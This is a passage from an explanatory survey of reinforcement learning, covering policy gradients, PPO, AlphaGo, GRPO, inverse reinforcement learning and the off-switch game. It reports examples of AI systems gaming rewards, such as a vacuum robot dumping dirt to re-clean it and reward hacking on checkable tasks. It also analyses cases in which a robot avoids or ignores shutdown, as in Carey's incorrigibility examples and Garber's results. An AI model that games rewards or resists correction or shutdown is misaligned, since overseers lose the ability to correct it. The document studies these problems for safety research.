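| First | 10 | +1.0 | −0.05 |
| Second | 11 | −1.1 | −0.05 |
| Average | 10.5 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The average change is the same in both columns, but without a baseline the agent needs many trials before the large swings cancel out. Subtracting b doesn't alter the average as long as b does not depend on the action. The action probabilities always add up to 1, so their slopes add up to 0, and multiplying that sum by b still gives 0. Williams could not show which baseline was best, though he noted a general belief that comparing the reward with a prediction of it worked better.

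In a task with many states, a good baseline is the value function V(s), since some states lead to high returns whatever the agent does. The difference between an action's value and the state's value is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Actor-critic methods learn both a policy, called the actor, and a value function, called the critic. Barto, Sutton and Anderson's pole-balancing program already had both parts in 1983. These methods can also use the critic to evaluate an action before the episode ends. If the critic's value is 5 for the current state and 6 for the next, and the action earns a reward of 1, then at a discount of 0.9 the estimated advantage is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4. The estimated advantage varies less than the full return, but an error in the critic's value for the next state will make the update wrong on average.

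### Why large steps ruin a policy

An RL agent collects its own data, so a bad update also spoils the data for the next one. Suppose the first of two actions earns 1 and the second earns 2. If the agent tries the first with a step size of 10 and no baseline, the actions' scores move from 0 to 5 and −5, and the agent will try the better action only about once in 22,000 attempts. Until then, every repetition of the first action makes it more likely.

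A small step size does not fully solve the problem, because the same change in the weights may barely affect the policy at one point in training and change it drastically at another. Very small steps also waste experience. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, a method that limits the change in the policy itself. TRPO measures that change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(old probability / new probability) over actions drawn from the old policy. The divergence is 0 if the policy has not changed. Moving a probability from 0.5 to 0.55 gives a divergence of 0.005, while the ruinous step in the example gives 4.3.

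TRPO uses data from the old policy to predict how much a new one would gain, multiplying each action's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This prediction ignores the fact that the new policy will reach different states, so it is reliable only for small changes. Schulman and colleagues proved how wrong it can be:

actual gain ≥ predicted gain − C × (largest KL divergence in any state)

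where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)² and ε is the size of the largest advantage. A policy that maximises the right-hand side can never be worse than the old one. But with ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, C is 39,600. The predicted gain cannot exceed 100 in that case, so the guarantee is empty once the divergence in any state passes about 0.0025.

Steps that small would make training far too slow. In practice, TRPO drops the penalty and limits the average divergence to 0.01, which would let a probability of 0.5 rise to about 0.57. Within that limit, it takes the step with the highest predicted gain. The proof therefore motivates the method but does not cover the version people run.

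### Simulated walking

The main tests used three simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The agent received the positions and speeds of the joints and chose the forces. Its reward was forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, plus 1 for every time step on which the hopper or walker had not fallen. For the walker, the researchers also subtracted a penalty for hard footfalls, to encourage a smooth walk rather than a hopping gait.

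In results averaged over five runs of each task, TRPO trained simulated agents to swim, hop and walk. The natural gradient, an earlier method that uses a fixed penalty instead of TRPO's fixed limit, worked on the easier tasks but never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. An agent could earn part of the reward on those two tasks by balancing on the spot. Earlier learned walkers had mostly relied on controllers with balance and stepping built in, whereas TRPO used a general-purpose neural network.

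The same program also played the seven Atari games from DQN's 2013 tests. It scored somewhat higher than DQN on four of them, including Enduro (535 against 470), but scored only 11 on Breakout, against DQN's 168. A second version restarted the simulator from states the agent had reached and tried several actions from each. This gives more accurate advantage estimates, but it can't be done with a physical robot, which can't be reset to an arbitrary point in its movement. This version scored 7,733 on Q\*bert, four times DQN's score, and did worse than the first version on four other games. Each result came from a single run, and the researchers warned that scores varied substantially between runs, so the small differences mean little.

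### A3C and PPO

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) replaced DQN's replay memory with many copies of a game running at once. The copies are in different situations, so their combined data are varied enough to train a network on-policy. In the asynchronous advantage actor-critic, or A3C, a learner in each copy plays a few steps, estimates the advantages of its actions and updates shared weights without waiting for the others. A small bonus for unpredictability keeps the policy from settling on one action too early.

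A3C beat the best previous Atari results in half the training time, on an ordinary 16-core processor without a graphics chip. It also learned to control simulated bodies and to find rewards in randomly generated 3D mazes. The published comparison of learning speed on five games was biased in favor of the new methods, because it averaged the best five of their 50 runs with different learning rates, whereas DQN's curve averaged five runs at fixed settings. Researchers at OpenAI, an AI company founded in 2015, later found that a version in which the copies wait for one another did as well or better, which means the benefit came from running games in parallel and not from the lack of coordination between copies.

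A3C and TRPO both discard their data after one update. Taking several steps on the same data would be cheaper, but the policy then drifts too far from the one that collected them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found a simple way to discourage this. Let ρ be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) maximises the average of

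min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. (This ε is a setting, usually 0.2, and has nothing to do with the ones above.) If an action had a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of +1, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.6 and is flat beyond that point. If the advantage was −1, the incentive to lower the probability stops at 0.4.

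The "min" ensures that PPO can still correct a change in the wrong direction. Suppose other updates have pushed a bad action's ratio up to 1.5. The clipped term would be −1.2 and the unclipped one −1.5, so PPO uses −1.5, and the objective still favors lowering the action's probability. Clipping removes the incentive to change the policy too much but doesn't prevent such changes. PPO therefore keeps the policy near the old one less strictly than TRPO does, but it needs only a few lines of extra code.

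An experiment on seven simulated robot tasks compared PPO with and without limits on policy updates. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average without a limit was negative because training left the agent much worse than random on HalfCheetah, a task with a two-legged runner. A KL penalty did nearly as well as clipping, averaging 0.74 with its best setting. PPO also trained a simulated humanoid to run towards moving targets and to get up again while cubes hit it.

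PPO had the highest average score over the whole of training on 30 of 49 Atari games, while ACER, an actor-critic method with a replay memory, had the highest on 18. ACER did better over the last 100 episodes, leading on 28 games to PPO's 19. PPO's main advantage was its simplicity, and it soon became the usual method for training language models on human comparisons.

### AlphaGo

Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and lasts about 150 moves, and before 2015 programs had reached only strong amateur level. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described, combined four components:

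1. **Imitation.** A 13-layer network learned to predict the moves of strong players from about 30 million positions on an online server. It was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier program. A second, much faster predictor was right 24 percent of the time.
2. **Policy-gradient self-play.** A copy of the imitation network played about 1.3 million games in a day and improved by REINFORCE, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It then beat the original in more than 80 percent of games.
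3. **A value network.** A third network learned to predict the winner of the improved policy's games from a single position.
4. **Tree search.** During a game, the program explored possible continuations, using the networks to decide which moves to examine and how good the resulting positions were.

Tesauro had worried that self-play without dice would produce strategies that work only against themselves. AlphaGo started from human play, sampled its training moves from the policy's probabilities, and played against a pool of its earlier versions. When the value network trained on whole games, it memorised who had won each one, because consecutive positions differ by a single stone and share the same result. The team fixed this by generating 30 million games and taking one position from each.

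The search builds a tree of positions one simulated game at a time. At each position it follows the move with the highest Q plus bonus, where Q is the move's average result so far and the bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N). P is the imitation network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. A move with P = 0.4 starts with four times the bonus of one with P = 0.1, but after three visits its bonus falls to the second move's starting level. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of a "rollout", a quick game that the fast predictor plays to the end. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has visited most.

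Reinforcement learning contributed less to AlphaGo than its reputation suggests. The search worked better with the imitation network than with the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues suggested that people consider a range of promising moves, whereas RL concentrates on a single best one. The self-play policy mattered because its games trained the value network. Their ratings, on a scale where a lead of 230 points means winning 79 percent of games, show how much that added:

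| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, the best rival program | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo without the value network | 2,416 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo on many machines | 3,140 |

The version without the value network used only search and the two predictors of human moves. It contained no reinforcement learning and was already far ahead of every other program. The value network added 474 points.

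In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-size Go without a handicap. Fan won two of five faster, informal games. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in Seoul.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, dropped the human games, the rollouts and the hand-made inputs for features such as captures. It started from random weights and used one network for both moves and values. Instead of using REINFORCE, training moved the network's probabilities towards the moves chosen by the search, which were usually better than the network's own. The improved network then made the next search stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee.

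### Random seeds and code details

Most claims in deep RL rest on comparing the average scores of a few training runs. Each run has a random "seed" that determines its starting weights and random choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings and different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves differed so much that anyone applying a standard test would have concluded they came from different algorithms (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways and the paper shows one, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often. Five runs were at the upper end of normal practice. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep RL paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, as did their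 own.

Code mattered as much as luck. Three published implementations of TRPO, with the same network design, gave these average scores:

| Implementation | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors' (2015) | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| Duan and colleagues' (2016) | 834 | 1,303 |
| OpenAI's (2017) | 205 | 2,828 |

The last implementation was the best of the three on Hopper and by far the worst on HalfCheetah. Network size could matter even more. PPO scored 2,790 on Hopper with two layers of 64 units each, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. A researcher who tuned a new method carefully and ran an older one at unsuitable settings could therefore report a large improvement due entirely to the settings.

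The ranking of algorithms also changed with the task. DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, was the best of four on HalfCheetah and the worst on the swimmer, while TRPO was the reverse. Henderson and colleagues recommended significance tests and fuller reporting, and criticised publishing only the best few runs, citing the A3C paper among others as examples. The differences they found are large enough to cast doubt on many claims that one algorithm is slightly better than another, but do not show that the main algorithms fail to work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still warned students in 2026 that a "single lucky seed is not evidence".

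### The same mathematics in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token and the policy is the model. If the task has a checkable answer, such as a maths problem with a known solution or a program that must pass tests, the reward can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The episode version of REINFORCE applies unchanged, with ∂ log π summed over every token of the answer.

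PPO would also need a critic, usually a second network about as large as the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided this in 2024 with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and their average reward serves as the baseline. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

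If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and PPO's clipping limits the update. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, for the same reason that DQN learned nothing in Montezuma's Revenge before it found the first key.

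The group average includes the answer being evaluated, so it breaks Williams's condition that the baseline must not depend on the action. This does little harm, because on its own it only shrinks the average update, by one-eighth in a group of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, since it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right.

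In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, the company applied GRPO directly to a model that had only learned to predict text, without first giving it worked examples of reasoning. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for following a set format. R1-Zero's accuracy on competition mathematics rose steeply, its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck its earlier steps. Its answers also mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek trained R1 on some written examples before the reinforcement learning. Checkable rewards still allow reward hacking, since a model may find a way to pass a test without solving the problem.

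New methods still start from the formulas of 2015 and 2017. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) begins from PPO's clipped objective. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) begins from TRPO's guarantee, with questions in place of states. It limits the KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over the new policy's answers. The same guarantee holds either way, and the two divergences are nearly equal for small changes, but they differ when a rare answer becomes common. If an answer's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1, the original divergence is about 0.10 and the reversed one about 0.37. Limiting the reversed divergence therefore does more to slow the spread of answers the old policy hardly ever gave.

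### New abilities or existing ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new. In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University gave models many attempts at each problem, both before and after the training. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more of the problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made the model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, and narrowed the range of solutions it tried.

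Both results can be true. Suppose a model solves problem A on half its attempts and problem B on 2 percent, and training changes these rates to 95 percent and zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 26 to 47.5 percent. But given 200 attempts at each problem, the original model is almost certain to solve A and has a 98 percent chance of solving B, while the trained model never solves B.

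One objection is that a model given many attempts has more chances to reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and a check of the final answer counts these as successes. Another is that the training may have been too short. In May 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported that a small model trained for longer and on more varied tasks than usual solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. This is evidence that such training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, though a finite number of failures cannot show that the original model had no chance of solving them.

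Mathematically, reinforcement learning could either create new abilities or only strengthen existing ones. REINFORCE strengthens only what the model produces, so it cannot directly reward a solution that never appears, but it can build one in stages. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right one time in ten, the whole solution appears once in ten billion attempts. If training on easier problems first raises the success rate on each step to 90 percent, the whole solution appears about once in three attempts. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and learned all its skill at Go from self-play, which shows that reinforcement learning can create abilities. A language model starts with a great deal of knowledge from its training text, and a short run of RL on familiar kinds of problem may add little to it.

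How much the distinction matters in practice also depends on the user. Someone who can check every answer automatically may be content with a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts. For someone who needs a correct answer the first time, raising that rate to 95 percent is a large gain, even if the original model could already find the solution.

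## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring the goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward a person or an animal was pursuing from a record of what they did. In every method described so far, somebody has to supply the reward. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998 in a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford University turned it into working methods, mainly for robots, and Russell later proposed IRL as a way to make powerful AI systems safe.

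The practical motive was that rewards are hard to write. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving, where a driver balances speed, following distance, choice of lane and much else. They could both drive but did not believe they could write down how much weight to give each. Repeating a good driver's exact path doesn't work, because the traffic is different each time. A learner that knows what the driver was trying to achieve can work out what to do in traffic the driver never met.

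### One behaviour, many rewards

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the learner knows the whole Markov decision process except the reward. In the simplest case it also knows the expert's complete policy, which is optimal for the missing reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their test for whether a candidate reward R explains that policy. For every other action a,

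(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)^(−1) R ≥ 0

P₁ holds the transition probabilities for the expert's actions, Pₐ holds those for action a, R lists the reward of each state, and I is the identity matrix. Solving the Bellman equation V = R + γP₁V gives (I − γP₁)^(−1) R, the list of state values under the expert's policy. The condition therefore requires that, from every state, the expert's action leads to states with an average value at least as high as any other action would give.

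A walker moves along a corridor with cells A, B and C, like the one in the first section, except that pushing right in C leaves the walker there. Pushing left in A leaves the walker in A. Each cell gives its reward on every step spent there, and the discount factor is 0.9. An observer sees that the walker always pushes right.

| Rewards of A, B, C | Values of A, B, C | Explains the behaviour? | Total margin |
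|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Yes | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 8.1, 9, 10 | Yes | 3.42 |
| −1, −1, 1 | 6.2, 8, 10 | Yes | 6.84 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.9, 1, 0 | No | – |

A reward of zero everywhere passes the test because it makes all actions equally good. It would be just as good an explanation for a walker who always pushed left.

To choose among the rewards that pass, Ng and Russell suggested two "natural heuristics". One is to prefer a reward under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by as much as possible. The last column of the table shows this margin summed over the three cells. The other is to prefer small rewards, by subtracting a penalty of λ times their total size. If each reward is capped, linear programming, a standard technique, finds the best answer quickly.

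In the corridor, with rewards capped between −1 and 1, the answer depends on λ. At λ = 1 the method gives rewards of −1, −1, 1. At λ = 2 it puts a reward only on C, and at λ = 4 it returns to zero everywhere. The walker did the same thing in all three cases, so λ reflects the designer's preference for simple answers, not evidence about the walker. The choice matters once the situation changes. If someone walled off C and opened an exit beside A, a learner using −1, −1, 1 would leave as fast as it could, because every step inside earns −1, while a learner rewarded only at C would have no reason to leave.

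### Matching an expert without knowing the reward

Pieter Abbeel was Andrew Ng's doctoral student at Stanford. Their 2004 method gets around the ambiguity by giving up on finding the true reward. It assumes only that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). For a driver, one feature might be 1 in the right-hand lane and 0 elsewhere, and another might be 1 during a collision. The expected return of a policy is then

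w · μ(π), where μ(π) = average of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

The list μ(π) gives the discounted total of each feature that the policy encounters. If the learner's totals equal the expert's, the two earn the same return under any weights, including the unknown true ones. Small differences in the totals change the return only slightly. Suppose the expert's totals are 6 for the right-hand lane and 0 for collisions, and the learner's are 5.9 and 0.05. If the true weights are 0.5 and −0.5, the expert's return is 3 and the learner's is 2.925.

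The algorithm looks for such a policy in four steps:

1. Start with a random policy and calculate its feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below a chosen tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary RL to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The program ends with a list of policies. A person can pick one, or the program can choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average counts as close as possible to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop always ends, and that enough demonstrations bring the learner's return close to the expert's. With 64 features, a discount of 0.99 and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return, their guarantee requires about 100,000 demonstrations for 95 percent confidence.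 But in a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, also with 64 features, the learner came near the expert's performance with only a handful. Programs that copied the expert's actions needed far more.

They also tested the method in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately terrible, and the program learned each style from that single recording. Four of the styles show how it treated collisions:

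| Style | Time in collision, demonstration | Time in collision, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Drive off the road on the right, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Stay in the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The drivers in the last two rows crashed equally often, but only one was trying to crash. The learned weights reflect this difference. They include a clear reward for collisions for that driver and almost none for the other, whose largest weights were a reward for the middle lane and penalties for the lanes on either side. A method that infers goals should ideally find this difference, but the theory doesn't guarantee it, because many other weights could have produced similar counts. The experiment also had no true reward to score the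 results against, and Abbeel and Ng picked each policy by inspection from 30 rounds of the algorithm.

### Helicopters

A radio-controlled helicopter was a harder test, because a learner that explores at random will crash it. Abbeel, Ng and their colleagues recorded an expert pilot's flights, fitted a simulator to them, and trained the controller in it. In 2006 they reported that the helicopter could perform flips and rolls by itself.

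The researchers used IRL more loosely than accounts of the work often suggest. The intermediate weights that the algorithm produced were often unsafe to fly with, so the researchers adjusted the weights by hand, changing those for which the helicopter's feature counts differed most from the pilot's.

In 2008 Adam Coates, Abbeel and Ng instead recorded several attempts at each difficult manoeuvre, since no pilot flies one perfectly, and estimated the path the pilot had been aiming for. They reported that the helicopter then flew better than the pilot had in the demonstrations, and it performed loops and a complete airshow. The method assumed that the pilot's mistakes were scattered around the intended path rather than all in the same direction.

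### Experts who make mistakes

Newer forms of IRL build the expert's mistakes into the mathematics. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), gave each possible reward a probability and updated it with every action they observed. They assumed that the expert picks better actions more often but not always:

P(a | s, R) is proportional to e^(αQ(s, a))

Here α represents how reliable the learner assumes the expert to be. Suppose the learner initially considers two rewards equally likely. Going left is better by 1 under the first reward, and going right is better by 1 under the second. If the expert goes left, the probability of the first reward rises to 88 percent at α = 2 but only to 62 percent at α = 0.5. The same action is therefore stronger evidence when the learner assumes a more reliable expert.

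In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University matched the expert's feature counts, as Abbeel and Ng had, but used the principle of maximum entropy to resolve the remaining ambiguity. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match those counts, they chose the one that makes the fewest further assumptions. They used the method to infer taxi drivers' route preferences from GPS records, on a road network with hundreds of thousands of segments. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called a later version of this method the most popular form of IRL.

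### Russell's argument for uncertain machines

Russell came to think that the usual way of building AI was itself dangerous. Someone writes down an objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can, which works only if the objective is complete and correct. His textbook with Peter Norvig describes a robot vacuum cleaner that gets a reward for each piece of dirt it picks up, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. A more capable machine with a wrong objective would also resist correction. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so the machine would have a reason to avoid being switched off even without a survival instinct.

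In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Russell, Dewey and Tegmark suggested IRL as one possible way for machines to acquire values that people cannot spell out. They pointed out that nobody could turn even a body of law into a utility function, since laws are written for people who can interpret them flexibly. Dewey had proposed in 2011 that an agent should be uncertain about its own utility function, but he had left open what should count as evidence about it. Russell proposed using human behaviour as that evidence. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he reduced the proposal to three principles: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from what people do.

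The argument depends on the second principle. A machine can treat a person's order to stop as information about its objective only if it is uncertain what that objective is.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary IRL doesn't fit this proposal well. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the reward it infers will try to get coffee for itself. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) fixed this by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

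They found a subtler fault in the assumption that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. A good teacher would show the robot both, and the robot would ask questions if it were a good pupil.

Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Abbeel (by then at Berkeley) and Russell therefore defined a game with two players, a human and a robot. It is a Markov decision process in which the next state depends on what both players do. Both try to maximise the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. On each step, both players see the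 state, act, and observe each other's action.

Their main theorem turns this two-player game into a problem for one decision-maker, a hypothetical coordinator who doesn't know θ. On each step, the coordinator chooses the robot's action and a rule specifying the human's action for each possible value of θ. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent cannot see the whole state. It has one hidden state for each combination of world state and θ. An optimal robot can therefore base its choices on only the current state and its probabilities for θ. Solving the problem is still hard, but far easier than solving a general game in which each player has private information. The theorem describes the best the human and robot could do if they agreed on their strategies in advance, which real people and robots usually can't.

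A small example from the paper shows why watching an expert is not always best. The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose θ is 0.52.

| | Human makes | Robot concludes and makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
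| Acting as if alone | 2 paperclips, worth 1.04 | θ averages 0.75, so 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 | 47.84 |
| Teaching | 1 of each, worth 1 | θ is near 0.5, so 50 of each, worth 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.04 and the pair gains more than 3. The example shows that acting as an expert can be worse than teaching, but not that the loss is large. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total from 69 to about 69.3.

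In the paper's experiment, a robot had to learn where the rewards lay on a grid. The expert's route went straight to the best spot, so the robot learned the location of that spot and little else. An instructive route passed through both areas of high reward and gave the robot a more accurate estimate of the rewards. Algorithms generated both routes, so the result shows how much a skilled teacher could help, but not whether people teach this way.

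### The off-switch game

Later in 2016 the same four researchers published *The Off-Switch Game*, which applies the idea to shutdown. In the game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how valuable it would be to the human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which.

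| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Waiting is best because the human will stop the robot in exactly the cases where the action would do harm. In general, if U is the unknown value of the action, the robot gains this much by waiting:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. With a human who always decides correctly, this is never negative, and it is zero only if the robot is sure that the action isn't harmful or sure that it isn't beneficial. An uncertain robot therefore has a positive reason to keep its off switch working. Orseau and Armstrong's safely interruptible agent, by comparison, is merely indifferent to interruption.

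### When the human or the robot is wrong

The result holds only if the human is both rational and informed. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability q. Waiting is worth 6 − 14q in the example, which beats switching off unless q is above 43 percent. But the robot tolerates less human error as it becomes more confident. If it is 90 percent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11q, so it will wait only if the human errs less than about 18 percent of the time. If it is 99 percent sure, that limit falls to about 2 percent.

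This can be the right behaviour. For example, a self-driving car should not stop on a motorway because a toddler pressed a button. In 2017 Smitha Milli and colleagues, including Russell, showed that when people are imperfect, a robot that acts on its best estimate of their preferences can serve them better than one that follows every order. But this advantage depends on the robot having a good model of the person.

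The human may also know less than the robot. In 2024 Andrew Garber and colleagues, again including Russell, studied an off-switch game in which each side can have private information. They found that an optimal robot sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. In the example above, the robot might have checked that the action is worth +10, while the human knows only that it averages −2. The human would then switch the robot off if asked, so the robot does better for both of them by not asking.

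Ryan Carey challenged a different assumption in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) What the robot learns from a shutdown order depends on its prior, the probabilities it started with, and on the set of rewards its programmers allowed for. Carey described cases in which a programming error in either one removes the robot's reason to obey. Suppose the robot starts out 99.9 percent sure that an action is worth +10, and believes that people press the shutdown button wrongly 5 percent of the time. After a press, it is still 98 percent sure that the action is good, and it carries on because doing so has an expected value of 9.4. A robot that started at 60 percent would drop to 7 percent and stop. If the true reward isn't among the possibilities the programmers listed, no evidence can lead the robot to it.

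Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on something much smaller than a correct prior over all human values, such as one simple module that engineers can verify. The usual reply is to give the robot a very broad prior, so that it never becomes mistakenly certain. That helps, but the robot then takes longer to learn, and nobody knows how to check that the prior is broad enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a related objection the problem of fully updated deference. Once the robot has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. This does no harm if what it has learned is right, but people would need to correct it at exactly this point if its model of them was wrong from the beginning.

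### Values or mistakes?

The most basic objection came from Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. What a person does depends on what they want and on how well they pursue it, and an observer sees only the combination. Imagine someone who plays a game of chess and loses:

| What the player wants | How the player chooses moves |
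|---|---|
| To win | Sensibly, with human errors |
| To lose | By the same process turned upside down, so that it works against the goal |
| To make exactly these moves | With perfect rationality |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |

All four explanations can be set up to predict the same moves in every position the player might face, so observing more behaviour can't tell them apart. In ordinary IRL, where the expert is known to be rational, watching the expert in new environments does narrow down the reward.

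Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation, as Solomonoff's theory of prediction does, doesn't solve this problem. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the last two in the table contain hardly anything else, so they are close to the shortest possible. The true explanation has to describe both human values and human biases, and there is good reason to expect it to be longer. The inferred goal can even be the exact opposite of what the player wants, as it is in the second explanation.

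People infer each other's goals all the time, evidently because they share assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, so the theorem does not show that learning values is impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that designers have to supply such assumptions, for instance that people who express regret usually mean it, because data can't replace them. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Berkeley tried to learn people's biases instead of assuming them. Learning the biases gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong ones, but the approximate planner this required lost more accuracy than the method gained.

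Even the record of behaviour can be difficult to obtain. *IRL in General Environments*, a short online proposal, points out that typical algorithms assume a list of human actions is already available. A machine with a camera first has to decide which events it sees are someone's actions, and what else that person could have done.

### Larger assistance games

Researchers now usually call these models assistance games, and for years they could solve only tiny ones. The coordinator in the 2016 theorem has to choose a rule that assigns a human action to every possible θ. With 5 human actions and 10 possible rewards, there are 5¹⁰ such rules, or nearly 10 million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoided searching through all these rules in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Because the human knows everything relevant, their program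 can work out the human's response to each θ separately. The solution is still optimal, and the method also allows for a human who isn't perfectly rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the simulated human taught and the robot interpreted its actions as teaching.

*AssistanceZero* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley, tackled a much larger problem. Its assistant helps a person construct a building in the video game Minecraft without being told the design. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, too many for a program to keep a separate probability for each. The assistant plans by tree search, as AlphaGo Zero did, and uses a neural network to predict the person's next actions and the rewards. It did better than assistants trained by imitation or by standard RL without planning. In a study with human participants, it significantly reduced the number of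 actions they needed to finish a building.

This is good evidence that an assistant can be useful while it is still unsure of the goal, which had been an open practical question about Russell's proposal. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a participant who wants a particular house has one fixed goal that a program can represent exactly, and a wrong guess only leaves a block that somebody has to remove. Carey's objection is about goals that the designers failed to represent, and Armstrong and Mindermann's is about people whose errors the designers failed to model. The building task was not designed to test either objection.

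## The people, meetings and money that linked the two fields

A handful of people at different institutions wrote most of the early papers on how an agent might treat its reward or its off switch. Orseau, for example, was at an agricultural university when he and Ring described the delusion box. Between 2014 and 2017, companies, universities and private donors began to pay for such research, and several people who built deep RL agents took part in it.

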